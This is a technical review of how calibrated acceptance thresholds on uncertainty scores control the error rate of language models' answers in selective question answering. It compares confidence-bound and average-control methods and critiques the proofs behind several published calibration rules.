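# Do calibrated acceptance thresholds hold a language model's error rate to a target when the uncertainty score changes?

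## Answering only when the uncertainty score is low

In selective question answering, a language model writes an answer to every question, and a separate procedure gives each answer an uncertainty score. The system returns an answer only if its score is low enough, and otherwise abstains. Language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so readers cannot easily tell them apart, and in a field such as medicine a wrong answer may do more harm than no answer.

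Choosing the cut-off is the difficult part. Recent work sets it using questions with known answers, so that wrong answers make up no more than a chosen share, say 10 per cent, of the answers the system gives. But researchers have proposed many ways of computing the uncertainty score, and these rank answers differently, so it is unclear whether the 10 per cent limit still holds after someone switches scores. The direct evidence dates mostly from June 2025 to November 2026, and nearly all of it comes from small open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) on question-answering benchmarks.

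### Model, score, grader, threshold

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) describes the setup that most of this literature shares. A fixed model produces one answer per question. An *uncertainty estimator* assigns the answer an *uncertainty score*, where a lower score means higher estimated reliability. A *grader* labels the answer right or wrong by comparing it with a reference answer. The system gives the answer if its score is at or below the *acceptance threshold*, t, and abstains otherwise. In actual use there is no reference answer, so the system decides using only the score.

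The grader determines what counts as an error. For multiple choice, it only has to compare option letters, but free text needs a rule for when two phrasings agree, and papers use different rules. On TriviaQA, a benchmark of trivia questions, *COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) counted an answer as right when its measured sentence similarity to the reference exceeded 0.7. *LEC* (Wang, Aniri and colleagues, 2025) used a similarity cutoff of 0.6. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) required an exact match with one of the accepted names, after tidying punctuation and articles. (Zhiyuan Wang is the first author of all three papers, so they are not independent.) Error rates measured under these different graders are not directly comparable. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question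 Answering* (Lin and Dong, 2026) accordingly requires a grading rule that stays the same from before calibration to the end of testing.

Calibration here means choosing t from data. Someone runs the model, the estimator and the grader on a *calibration set* of labelled questions, then picks t by a stated rule. Extending the results to future questions requires *exchangeability*, the assumption that shuffling the calibration and future questions together would not change their joint distribution. Less formally, only chance decides which set a question lands in. Benchmark experiments satisfy this assumption by splitting one dataset at random, usually a hundred times or more. In real use, the assumption may fail because people may later ask different kinds of questions. It covers pairs of score and label, not just questions, so the model, estimator and grader must be the same for both sets.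 Some of the proofs need the stronger assumption that the questions are independent draws from a single distribution.

*Coverage* is the share of all questions that the system answers. *Power* is the share of correct answers that it accepts. The *base error rate* is the model's error rate when it answers everything. The quantity to control is the *accepted-answer error rate*, the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

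P(wrong | score ≤ t) = E[wrong and accepted] / E[accepted]

Here, "wrong and accepted" equals 1 if an answer is both and 0 otherwise, "accepted" equals 1 if the answer's uncertainty score is at or below t and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over questions. The ratio is awkward to control because changing t changes both the numerator and the denominator. If t is so low that no answer is accepted, the ratio is undefined. The *target risk level*, α, is the highest ratio the user will tolerate.

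Papers call the ratio selection-conditioned error rate (SCER), selective risk or, loosely, false discovery rate (FDR). Papers also differ on what "power" means. Dong and Shinnou use the word for coverage. *COIN*, by Wang and colleagues, uses it for the share of correct answers accepted, but enters a zero for every trial in which the test error exceeds the target. Its average power therefore also depends on how often the test error stayed within the target.

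### Ten ranked answers

The table lists ten hypothetical answers in order of score. Each row gives the rates that result from setting t to that row's score.

| Rank | Score | Grade | Coverage | Accepted-answer error rate | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | right | 10% | 0% | 14% |
| 2 | 0.05 | right | 20% | 0% | 29% |
| 3 | 0.09 | right | 30% | 0% | 43% |
| 4 | 0.14 | wrong | 40% | 25% | 43% |
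| 5 | 0.20 | right | 50% | 20% | 57% |
| 6 | 0.31 | right | 60% | 17% | 71% |
| 7 | 0.38 | right | 70% | 14% | 86% |
| 8 | 0.55 | wrong | 80% | 25% | 86% |
| 9 | 0.71 | right | 90% | 22% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.90 | wrong | 100% | 30% | 100% |

The base error rate, shown in the bottom row, is 30 per cent. With t at 0.38, the system answers seven of the ten questions and gets one wrong. The formula gives an error rate on answered questions of (1/10) / (7/10), or about 14 per cent. The system keeps six of the seven correct answers it would give if it answered every question.

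As the threshold rises, the error rate increases with each wrong answer accepted and decreases with each right one, so it goes from 0% to 25%, falls to 14% and rises again. Much of the difficulty in the proofs comes from these reversals.

The AUROC is a common measure of how well a score ranks answers. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. The three wrong and seven right answers in the invented list make 21 pairs, and the wrong answer has the higher score in 16 of them, so the AUROC is 0.76. Random scores would average 0.5. The scores that Lin and Dong tested on real benchmarks had AUROCs from 0.69 to 0.78, so the invented score ranks answers about as well as the scores practitioners have.

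### How the estimators work

For multiple choice, the model assigns a likelihood to each option label. In their 2026 paper, Wang and colleagues rescale these likelihoods into probabilities p₁ to p_K that sum to one over the K options, and then take the *option entropy*:

U = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_K log p_K) / log K

Option entropy is 0 when one option holds all the probability and 1 when all options are equally likely. A simpler score is *one minus the top option probability*. Both scores use the same probabilities, but they can differ on which of two answers is safer. Suppose the option probabilities are 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10 for one question, and 0.55, 0.45, 0 and 0 for another. One minus the top probability is 0.30 for the first and 0.45 for the second, so the first answer counts as safer. Option entropy is 0.68 for the first and 0.50 for the second, which reverses the order. Salem,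 Pontes and colleagues (2026) describe another score, the negative log-likelihood of the chosen option, in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*. If it uses the same rescaled probabilities, it ranks answers in the same order as one minus the top probability.

Option entropy can be computed without access to the model's probabilities. In one set of tests in *LEC*, Wang and colleagues asked each question 20 more times and used the frequency of each option instead.

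Free text has no fixed list of options. *Mean token negative log-likelihood* works on a single answer. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a probability in the light of what precedes it. The score is the average over the T tokens of the answer:

U = −(1/T) Σ log p(token | question, earlier tokens)

Dividing by T stops long answers from looking uncertain just because they are long. But the score still measures wording, so a model may look unsure when it spreads its probability over several phrasings of one correct answer. Lin and Dong note this weakness in likelihood-based scores in general.

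*Semantic entropy* avoids this problem by sampling several answers to the same question, often ten. It groups answers with the same meaning and takes the entropy of the groups' shares. In *LEC*, Wang and colleagues group two answers when a classifier labels each as entailing the other. Ten answers in one group score 0, and a split of eight and two scores 0.50 with natural logarithms. *Word-sequence entropy* is a related score that accounts for some words and sequences contributing more to the meaning than others.

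Graph-based agreement scores also start from sampled answers, but they skip the hard grouping. Zhen Lin, Shubhendu Trivedi and Jimeng Sun proposed three of them in *Generating with Confidence* (2023). Each sampled answer becomes a point in a graph, and the line between two points carries a weight for how strongly the two answers agree. Call the matrix of weights W, and let D be the diagonal matrix that holds each answer's total agreement with the others. The *degree score*, in the form that *LUQ* (2024) gives, is trace(m − D)/m² for m answers, which amounts to the average disagreement between pairs. The *eigenvalue score* uses the graph's normalised Laplacian, L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2), whose eigenvalues are λ₁ to λ_m:

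U = Σ max(0, 1 − λ_k)

If the sampled answers agree fully within groups and not at all across them, L has one zero eigenvalue for each group and the sum equals the number of distinct meanings. Partial agreement gives fractional values, and *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (2025) presents the score as a continuous refinement of that count. *Eccentricity* uses the eigenvectors of L to give the answers coordinates, then measures how far they lie from their centre.

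The estimator that needs the least compute is *stated confidence*, which prompts the model for its confidence in an answer and subtracts that number from one to get the score. If the model gives only a handful of round numbers, many answers share a score, and a threshold can only accept or reject them all together. Semantic entropy from ten samples is also coarse, but less so.

### A good ranking need not be a probability

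None of these scores has to equal the chance that an answer is wrong. Wang and colleagues write that their option probabilities "need not themselves be calibrated", and *Generating with Confidence* calls its raw confidence scores "hardly interpretable". Dong and Shinnou use the score only to rank answers. If the scores change but their order doesn't, and the threshold moves to match, the system accepts the same answers.

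An uncertainty score can separate right answers from wrong ones without being an accurate probability of error. If a score were 0.90 for every right answer and 0.91 for every wrong one, it would be a very poor estimate of the probability of error, but accepting only answers that score 0.90 or lower would separate them perfectly. Conversely, a score that gives every answer the base error rate is accurate as a probability but doesn't help in choosing which answers to accept.

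### Why a threshold chosen by eye carries no guarantee

Only seven answers in the table support 0.38 as a threshold for a 15 per cent target, which is too few to rely on. If the true error rate below 0.38 were 30 per cent, a sample of seven answers would still contain at most one error about a third of the time. Testing ten thresholds and choosing the highest one that passes makes it even more likely that the chosen threshold passed by luck.

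No gap in the scores separates right answers from wrong ones. In *LEC*, Wang and colleagues plotted scores against correctness on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice benchmark of everyday reasoning, and found wrong answers in nearly every score interval for both an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model.

Lin and Dong tested two informal rules for setting the threshold at a 15 per cent error target. One cuts at the median score, and the other takes the largest threshold whose observed error on the calibration set is within the target. Over 100 random splits, with two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and two benchmarks, the test error exceeded the target in 61 to 93 per cent of splits. The median rule takes no account of the target, so it could hardly do better except by accident. The second rule uses the target but leaves no margin for chance. It can be expected to miss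 in roughly half the splits even without a search, and searching for the largest threshold makes misses more frequent. Calibrated rules build in a margin, for instance by requiring an upper confidence bound on the error rate, and not just the observed rate, to stay within α. Salem and colleagues contrast an explicit error budget with a threshold "tuned by hand".

### The target is a ceiling

A system's error rate may be well below the target α, sometimes because the rule for accepting answers is conservative. At the same 15 per cent target, the most conservative bound that Lin and Dong tried produced average error rates of 10 to 11 per cent, but it rejected correct answers that could have been accepted without exceeding the target.

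The other reason is that the model may already meet the target without abstaining. Dong and Shinnou report an error rate of 8.8 per cent for Qwen2.5-14B on TriviaQA at targets of 15, 20 and 25 per cent alike. This is the model's base error rate, because the system answered every question. Wang and colleagues report 4.68 per cent error at a 20 per cent target for Qwen2.5-32B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, with coverage of 99.86 per cent. Results like these are weak evidence for any calibration method, because the threshold rejected almost no answers. An error rate below the target should be reported with the coverage and the base error rate.

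If no threshold passes the calibration rule, the target is *infeasible* for that model and score, and the system abstains on every question.

### Three ways for the score to change

In a *recalibrated replacement*, someone switches to a new estimator and derives a new threshold from its scores on the calibration set. Lin and Dong did this when they compared semantic entropy with word-sequence entropy, and option entropy with one minus the top probability.

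*Selection among scores* means computing several scores for the same calibration questions, deriving a threshold for each, and keeping the score that gives the best result on those questions, usually the highest coverage.

A *carried-over threshold* is a cut-off that stays the same after the uncertainty estimator changes. This can happen unintentionally. Drawing five samples instead of ten, changing the classifier that groups answers by meaning, and updating the underlying model all produce a different score under the same name.

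## Proofs that bound the error of each chosen threshold

A calibration run produces one particular threshold, and users have to live with whatever error rate it has. *High-probability control* is a promise about that threshold: with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration set, its true accepted-answer error rate is at most α. Suppose δ is 0.05 and many teams each calibrate on their own random sample of questions. On average, no more than one team in twenty should end up with a threshold whose true error rate exceeds the target. A team whose rule finds no acceptable threshold counts as a success, because a system that never answers makes no errors. (Average control, which limits the error only across all calibration sets taken together, has different proofs.)

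### A threshold fixed in advance

Suppose someone picks a threshold t before seeing any calibration data, and n calibration answers then score at or below it. Let R be the true error rate at this threshold. If the questions are independent draws from one distribution, each of the n accepted answers is wrong with probability R, independently of the others, so the number of wrong answers, k, follows a binomial distribution with n trials and probability R. Dong and Shinnou derive this by sorting the calibration answers into three categories (rejected, accepted and right, accepted and wrong) and conditioning on how many the threshold accepts. They state the theorem for exchangeable data, but their proof uses independence. Exchangeable answers can tend to be right or wrong together, and then k is not binomial.

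The observed rate k/n may be lower than R by luck. Calibration therefore uses an *upper confidence bound*, B, a value that R exceeds with probability at most δ. The threshold passes if B is at or below α. Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound in closed form:

B = k/n + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

The Clopper–Pearson bound comes from the binomial distribution itself. For k below n, it is the rate r that solves

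P( Binomial(n, r) ≤ k ) = δ

Software computes the bound as the 1 − δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. If R were above this value, the probability of seeing k or fewer errors would be below δ. So R exceeds the bound only when the calibration set contains unusually few errors, which happens with probability at most δ.

In the list of ten answers, seven pass the threshold of 0.38, and one of those seven is wrong. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the error rate at δ = 0.05 is then 52 per cent.

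Hoeffding's bound is looser than the Clopper–Pearson bound because it holds for any quantity between 0 and 1, so it must allow for the largest possible variance. Right-or-wrong grades have that variance only when half the answers are wrong. At error rates of 5 or 10 per cent, their variance is much smaller, which the Clopper–Pearson bound accounts for.

### The smallest number of answers that can pass

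The easiest case to work out is a calibration set with no errors among the accepted answers. The probability of seeing none is (1 − r)ⁿ, so the Clopper–Pearson bound is 1 − δ^(1/n). It falls to α or below once

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / −ln(1 − α)

The condition for Hoeffding's bound is n ≥ ln(1/δ) / 2α². The table gives the minimum n for δ = 0.05. The rows for 20 candidate thresholds use a stricter level, δ/20, as explained below.

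| Bound | Candidate thresholds | Error-free answers needed for a 5% target | Error-free answers needed for a 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | 1 | 59 | 29 |
| Hoeffding | 1 | 600 | 150 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 20 | 117 | 57 |
| Hoeffding | 20 | 1,199 | 300 |

The number of accepted answers required rises with each error. For a 10 per cent target with a single threshold, the Clopper–Pearson bound requires 46 accepted answers if one is wrong, 61 if two are and 76 if three are. Three errors in 76 is an observed rate of 4 per cent, so with a small calibration set the observed error rate must be well below the target for the threshold to pass.

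These figures are numbers of accepted answers, not labelled questions. If a threshold accepts a fifth of the questions, getting 59 accepted answers requires about 295 labelled questions.

Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, calls the minimum a certification floor and shows how severe it can be. One of the models tested, Qwen3-8B, got about 9 per cent of grade-school mathematics problems wrong and had 74 calibration problems. With the target set at the model's base error rate, δ at 0.10 and 20 candidate thresholds, the floor is 58 answers. An uncertainty score of modest quality would have to keep all of the roughly seven wrong answers out of the 58 it ranks as most reliable, which make up 78 per cent of the calibration set.

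The floor also limits guarantees for subgroups. Salem and colleagues want the error rate to stay within the target in every group of questions at once, so they divide δ among the groups. With ten groups and δ = 0.05, each group would need at least 51 error-free accepted answers for a 10 per cent target, before any search over thresholds. Salem and colleagues drop the groups that are too small to pass, which leaves a larger share of δ for the others.

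### Why a search needs its own correction

The most useful threshold is the largest one that passes the test, because it lets the model answer the most questions. Finding it means testing many thresholds. The error rate among accepted answers can fall as well as rise when the threshold is loosened, so a looser threshold may pass even though a stricter one fails. But each test has up to a δ chance of passing a threshold that it should fail, so testing them all and keeping the largest that passes can raise the chance of choosing a bad threshold above δ.

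Testing every threshold at level δ can make the probability of a wrong pass higher than δ. Suppose the uncertainty score carries no information and the model gets just over 10 per cent of questions wrong. Every threshold then has a true error rate just above a 10 per cent target, so any pass is a mistake. If the calibration answers are sorted by score and the Clopper–Pearson test is run at δ = 0.05 after each one, the earliest possible pass comes at 29 answers, all of them right, which has a probability of 0.9²⁹, or 4.7 per cent. The next opportunities come at 46 answers with one error, 61 with two and 76 with three, which raise the cumulative probability of a pass to 7.2, 9.0 and 10.3 per cent respectively.

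Each of these tests, taken alone, passes a bad threshold less than 5 per cent of the time. But a scan of 76 calibration answers returns a bad threshold about twice as often as δ allows, and a longer list raises that rate. Twenty independent tests, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false pass, would produce at least one 64 per cent of the time. Neighbouring thresholds accept mostly the same answers, so the chance of a false pass grows more slowly here as tests are added.

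### Dividing δ among the candidates

The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of candidate thresholds, K. The user fixes these thresholds before seeing the calibration data and computes each one's error bound at level δ/K. Each bound is too low with probability at most δ/K, so the probability that at least one is too low is at most δ. If none is too low, every threshold that passes has a true error rate within α, and the user can safely take the largest. *I-CALM* (2026) gives this procedure for language-model answers, with Clopper–Pearson bounds on a preset grid.

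The minimum sample size grows only with the logarithm of K, the number of candidate thresholds, so the correction for testing more candidates increases slowly. With 2,500 accepted answers and a 10 per cent target, a single threshold passes if its observed error rate is about 9.0 per cent or lower. The limit falls to about 8.3 per cent with 20 candidates and about 7.5 per cent with 5,000. When only dozens of answers are accepted, however, the correction can rule out every threshold that would otherwise pass, leaving no coverage.

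The proof requires candidate thresholds that don't depend on the calibration data. Dong and Shinnou suggest an evenly spaced grid over the range of the score, or quantiles taken from a separate pilot sample. In their 2026 paper on stability-compensated calibration, Wang and colleagues choose candidates using one part of the data and test them on another.

Balaji fixes ranks instead of score values. The rule takes the k-th lowest score in the calibration set and tests only the answers strictly below it. Given that score, those k − 1 answers are independent draws from all the answers that score below it, so the binomial argument still works. One could therefore test at every score in a calibration set of 5,000, using level δ/5,000 each time. With δ = 0.05, the minimum would be 110 error-free answers for a 10 per cent target and 225 for a 5 per cent target, both small relative to the 5,000 labelled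 questions.

### Testing in order and stopping at the first failure

Fixed-sequence testing tests each threshold at the full δ instead of dividing δ among them. It follows an order set before calibration, usually from strictest to loosest, stops at the first failure and returns the last threshold that passed.

The first bad threshold is the earliest one in the testing order whose true error rate exceeds α. Because the procedure stops at the first failure, it can return a bad threshold only if the first bad one passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. This holds even if the error rate doesn't rise steadily along the sequence. If the procedure continued after a failure, it would have more chances to pass another bad threshold by luck, as in the scan of 76 answers.

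If the procedure begins at the strictest threshold, it can stop at once, because that threshold may accept too few answers to pass even with no errors. Balaji calculates that, at δ = 0.10, a sequence beginning with nine accepted answers never returns a threshold for any target below 23 per cent. Beginning instead at the first threshold that passes roughly doubled average coverage in Balaji's tests, from 21 to 43 per cent, with the target at each model's base error rate. But the starting point then depends on the data, and Balaji notes that this version has no validity proof. In the example with the uninformative score, it would return a bad threshold exactly as often as the full scan.

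Balaji's own remedy uses separate training data to set both the thresholds and the starting point for testing. Testing begins where the expected number of accepted answers is a multiple of the floor, which is chosen by simulation before calibration. Starting at the floor works badly because a single error there ends the search.

Balaji compared this with the Bonferroni rule on seven open-weight models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, using three uncertainty scores and 67 to 158 calibration problems per model. With the target at three quarters of the base error rate, average coverage rose from 5 to 16 per cent, and the share of calibration draws that produced any threshold rose from 10 to 28 per cent. In most draws, the system still abstained on everything.

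### Earlier work on classifiers

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied the exact binomial test to image classifiers before it was used on language models. Their algorithm sorts m calibration images by confidence and finds the threshold by binary search, so it needs only about log₂ m tests (13 for 5,000 images), each at δ divided by the number of tests. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs, with a target error rate of 1 per cent and δ = 0.001, their classifier answered 78.6 per cent of test images and got 0.92 per cent of those wrong.

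The proof treats each threshold the search visits as fixed in advance, but every step after the first depends on the error counts from earlier steps. Correcting for all m thresholds the search might visit would fix the proof but make the bound slightly looser.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats threshold selection as hypothesis testing. For each threshold, the null hypothesis is that the true error rate exceeds α, and the threshold passes if this hypothesis is rejected. The p-value is P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ k), which is at most δ exactly when the Clopper–Pearson bound is at most α. The main theorem allows any testing procedure that keeps the probability of one or more false passes to at most δ, such as Bonferroni or fixed-sequence testing. The user may then choose any threshold that passes, even using the same calibration data to decide.

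Angelopoulos and colleagues tested selective classification on ImageNet, a large image benchmark, with a 15 per cent error target, δ = 0.10 and 1,001 candidate thresholds. They discarded any threshold that accepted fewer than 25 calibration images. With these settings, a threshold needs at least 15 accepted images to pass if none are errors, and with 25 it can pass with one error. The cut-off therefore keeps the sequence of tests from ending too early.

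### COIN's rule and its proof

*COIN*, which Wang and colleagues released in 2025 and published in the proceedings of the AAAI conference in March 2026, applies these bounds to language models' answers. For each candidate threshold, the method counts the accepted and the wrong calibration answers and computes either a Clopper–Pearson or a Hoeffding bound, with δ = 0.05 in the experiments. It then chooses

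t̂ = sup { t : B(t′) ≤ α for all t′ ≤ t }

The chosen threshold t̂ is the largest one such that it and every stricter threshold pass. The stated guarantee is P(R(t̂) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ.

Wang and colleagues apply no Bonferroni correction. They argue that the rule makes one unnecessary because the true error rate is "typically non-decreasing" as the threshold rises. Their appendix proves only that each bound holds for one fixed threshold, and they give no proof that the bound also holds for the chosen threshold.

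Taken literally, though, the formula is fixed-sequence testing over a continuous range of thresholds, and the argument about the first bad threshold applies whether or not the error rate rises steadily. In practice, if every answer has a different score, the literal rule would abstain at any ordinary target, because the strictest threshold that accepts anything accepts only one answer, and the Clopper–Pearson bound on its error rate is at least 95 per cent.

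Yet *COIN* reports high power on multiple-choice questions, where the score is option entropy and ties should be uncommon. The procedure actually used is therefore probably the one in the paper's description of its implementation, which takes the largest threshold whose bound is within α and doesn't mention the stricter ones. This procedure is an uncorrected search, and a steadily rising error rate would not fix it, since the search still fails too often in the example with the uninformative score, where the error rate is constant.

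*COIN* is better suited to semantic entropy, where its literal rule is both valid and usable. The default ten sampled answers can form only 42 combinations of group sizes, so there are at most 42 possible scores, which can be listed before calibration. All the answers whose ten samples agree share a score of 0, so the strictest threshold may already accept a large number. A Bonferroni correction for 42 candidates would also be practical, requiring as few as 64 error-free answers for a 10 per cent target.

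### CIC's theorem and its algorithm

Dong and Shinnou's method is confidence-interval-based calibration (CIC). Unlike *COIN*, it has a complete proof for a threshold chosen by search. The method computes a bound at δ/K for each of K thresholds fixed in advance, then selects the largest threshold that passes. The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the method either returns no threshold or returns one whose true error rate is at most α. The proof is the Bonferroni argument given above.

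The algorithm they print is a different procedure. It goes through every score in the calibration set, from lowest to highest, and computes each bound at δ rather than δ/K. Each threshold that passes replaces the stored one, and the loop continues after failures, so the output is the largest passing threshold in the list.

Dong and Shinnou acknowledge part of the discrepancy, writing that strict theory requires a grid fixed in advance and that scanning all calibration scores would need an extra data split or a correction for simultaneous testing. They then justify using δ in place of δ/K by calling their procedure fixed-sequence testing, but it isn't, because it doesn't stop. They reason that the error rate tends to decrease as the threshold increases. That applies to scores for which higher thresholds are stricter, but higher thresholds on their score are looser.

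So the theorem does not cover the algorithm, and the promised guarantee is false in general with the Clopper–Pearson bound. The example with the uninformative score is an exact counterexample. With 76 calibration answers and δ = 0.05, the same scan returns a bad threshold 10.3 per cent of the time.

The practical effect is probably small when the score is informative and the calibration set is large. A threshold is most likely to pass by luck when its true error rate is only slightly above α, so most violations should be slight. Hoeffding's bound is also conservative at low targets. With 2,500 accepted answers and a 10 per cent target, a single threshold passes only if its observed error rate is about 7.6 per cent or lower, which is nearly as strict as Clopper–Pearson with a correction for 5,000 thresholds. The average test error rates in the paper cannot show whether the guarantee holds,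 because it concerns how often an individual threshold's error rate exceeds the target.

Running the algorithm on a preset grid at δ/K, as the theorem requires, would repair the method. So would fixing a sensible starting point and the order of the thresholds in advance, then testing them until the first failure.

Other recent papers search similarly but claim weaker guarantees. *Symmetry-Aware Likelihood-Orbit Aggregation for Selective Left-Right Claim Verification* (2026) describes a scan of all distinct calibration scores with uncorrected Clopper–Pearson bounds, and explicitly claims no finite-sample guarantee for the result. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, calibrate a language model that judges other models' answers. They search for the best pair of thresholds, one for verdicts from the judge's own knowledge and one for verdicts after a web search.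 Their guarantee covers any fixed pair, and they also report a Bonferroni version because the search tests many pairs. If each threshold had 1,000 candidate scores, there would be a million pairs, and the Bonferroni version would need at least 160 error-free answers to meet a 10 per cent target at δ = 0.05.

### When the rule rarely returns a threshold

Even a fully corrected procedure guarantees less than users may assume. The probability 1 − δ covers all calibration draws, including those in which the target is infeasible, but users rely only on thresholds that the procedure returns. Balaji points out that if the procedure returns a threshold with probability P, the chance that a returned threshold is bad can be as high as δ/P. With δ = 0.10 and P = 0.28, that is 36 per cent. If P is no greater than δ, every threshold the procedure returns could be bad without violating the guarantee.

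Balaji tested this in simulations where the true error rate is known, using the Bonferroni rule with δ = 0.10. With an AUROC of 0.82, 154 calibration problems and a target of three quarters of the base error rate, the rule returned a threshold in 56 per cent of draws, and 0.3 per cent of those thresholds were bad. With an AUROC of 0.76, 78 problems and a target of half the base error rate, it returned a threshold in only 0.4 per cent of draws, and 69 per cent of those were bad. The failure rate across all draws, including abstentions, never exceeded 0.3 per cent. Most of the bad thresholds missed the target by a small margin. In the settings with enough failures to measure, their median true error rate was 4 to 12 per cent above the target in relative terms, so a bad threshold for a 10 per cent target would typically give an error rate of about 10.4 to 11.2 per cent.

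## Proofs that bound the error only on average

*Average control* limits the error rate across many calibration runs taken together. If a large number of teams each calibrate on their own random sample, at most a share α of all their systems' answers combined will be wrong in the long run. A single team's threshold can still have a true error rate well above α, as long as other teams' error rates are low enough to offset it.

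Teams that answer more questions count for more in the pooled error rate. Suppose half the teams answer 80 per cent of their questions and get 9 per cent of those answers wrong, while the other half answer 20 per cent and get 14 per cent wrong. Overall, 10 per cent of the pooled answers are wrong. A 10 per cent target therefore holds on average, even though half the teams exceed it.

A rule designed to limit only the average error can leave a smaller safety margin than a confidence bound, so it rejects fewer correct answers. Proving that the average error stays within α is hard when the threshold comes from a search.

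### From a ratio to a sum

In *LEC*, whose title stands for linear expectation constraints, Wang and colleagues get rid of the ratio in the accepted-answer error rate. With "wrong" and "accepted" each equal to 1 or 0, the target is

E[wrong × accepted] / E[accepted] ≤ α

If the system accepts anything at all, E[accepted] is positive. Multiplying both sides by it and moving everything to the left gives an equivalent condition:

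E[(wrong − α) × accepted] ≤ 0

The quantity inside the expectation is the *linear loss* of one answer. It is 0 for a rejected answer, −α for an accepted right answer and 1 − α for an accepted wrong one. At a 20 per cent target, each accepted right answer subtracts 0.2 from the total loss and each accepted wrong answer adds 0.8, so four right answers cancel one wrong one.

### LEC's rule

LEC's rule adds up the linear losses of the calibration answers that a threshold accepts, then takes the largest threshold whose sum is at most −1:

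t̂ = max { t : Σ (wrong − α) ≤ −1, summed over calibration answers with score ≤ t }

A threshold that accepts s calibration answers, k of them wrong, meets the condition if k − αs ≤ −1, which is the same as (k + 1)/s ≤ α. So the rule adds one imaginary error to the count and requires the resulting error rate to be at most the target α.

The table shows the rule applied to the ten ranked answers from the first section, with a 30 per cent target. Each right answer lowers the sum by 0.3 and each wrong one raises it by 0.7.

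| Rank | Score | Grade | Sum of (wrong − 0.3) | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | right | −0.3 | no |
| 2 | 0.05 | right | −0.6 | no |
| 3 | 0.09 | right | −0.9 | no |
| 4 | 0.14 | wrong | −0.2 | no |
| 5 | 0.20 | right | −0.5 | no |
| 6 | 0.31 | right | −0.8 | no |
| 7 | 0.38 | right | −1.1 | yes |
| 8 | 0.55 | wrong | −0.4 | no |
| 9 | 0.71 | right | −0.7 | no |
| 10 | 0.90 | wrong | 0.0 | no |

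Only the threshold of 0.38 passes. A search that stopped at the first failure would miss it, so the rule has to check every score. At a 15 per cent target, the sum at rank 7 would be −0.05, and no threshold would pass.

LEC's rule leaves a much smaller margin below the target error rate than a confidence bound does. For a 10 per cent target, it requires 10 accepted calibration answers if none is wrong, 20 if one is and 30 if two are. The Clopper–Pearson bound for a single threshold at δ = 0.05 requires 29, 46 and 61. With 2,500 accepted answers, LEC's rule allows an observed error rate of 9.96 per cent, compared with about 9.0 per cent for Clopper–Pearson. With that many answers, a threshold with a true error rate of 10.5 per cent would pass LEC's test about one time in five.

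Wang and colleagues published a theorem for this rule at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026. If the calibration and future questions are exchangeable, the average error rate of accepted answers is at most α, whatever the size of the calibration set. The lay summary on the conference site makes the stronger claim that "the error rate is kept within that limit", and omits that the theorem concerns an average.

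### The step that fails

Conformal risk control (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2024) is the usual way to prove guarantees that hold on average for small samples. It applies to losses that never decrease as the threshold loosens. One such loss is 1 when an answer is wrong and accepted, and 0 otherwise, since accepting more answers can never turn a 1 into a 0.

The proof compares the real threshold, computed from the n calibration answers plus an allowance for the worst loss a new answer could have, with a hypothetical one computed from the calibration answers and the new answer together. The hypothetical threshold depends on all n + 1 answers in the same way, so the new answer's expected loss there equals the expected average loss, which is within the target. The allowance makes the real threshold at least as strict as the hypothetical one. Since loss can only grow as the threshold loosens,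 the new answer's expected loss at the real threshold is also within the target.

The last step fails for the linear loss because a stricter threshold can raise the loss as well as lower it. Rejecting a right answer raises that answer's loss from −α to 0, while rejecting a wrong answer lowers its loss from 1 − α to 0. As Lin and Dong point out, the finite-sample theorem of conformal risk control therefore doesn't cover LEC's loss.

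LEC's proof treats the new answer's expected loss at t̂ as equal to the average loss of all n + 1 answers at t̂, without making such a comparison. That average is negative because the calibration answers' losses sum to −1 or less and the new answer adds less than 1.

The equality would hold in expectation if the threshold were fixed in advance. But the rule picks t̂ because the calibration answers below it have a low sum, and the new answer does not affect that choice. The calibration answers therefore look better at t̂ than a new answer will. The proof for LEC's extension, in which a second model handles the questions the first one declines, contains the same step.

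In their paper on stability-compensated calibration, Wang and colleagues identify the error and present a corrected method, which they call SC-LEC. The paper shares three authors with *LEC*, including the first author.

### A useless score defeats every such rule

The failure is easiest to see when the score carries no information. Suppose a model gets 40 per cent of questions wrong, the target is 20 per cent, and the score is a random number. If the five lowest-scoring calibration answers all happen to be right, their sum is −1 and a threshold passes. Thresholds that accept more answers can also pass, and at least one threshold passes in about 11 per cent of calibration sets of 25 or more answers. In the other runs, the system abstains and accepts no answers. Because the score is random, 40 per cent of the answers it does accept are wrong on average, twice the target.

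This argument applies to any calibration rule that sometimes accepts answers, not only to LEC. The calibration results that lead the rule to accept could also come, with some small probability, from a model with a high error rate and a useless score. That model's accepted answers are wrong at its full base error rate, so the average exceeds the target. Therefore, no rule that ever accepts answers can keep this ratio within α for all models and scores, even when the questions are independent.

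Wang and colleagues give a counterexample to a version of their own method. The only candidate threshold accepts every answer, the base error rate is 40 per cent and the target is 20 per cent. The method checks that the threshold is safe on a first sample of 20 answers, which contains no errors about once in 27,000 tries. The system therefore sometimes answers, and 40 per cent of its answers are wrong. Abstaining whenever the check fails doesn't help, because the error rate is calculated only over the questions the system answers.

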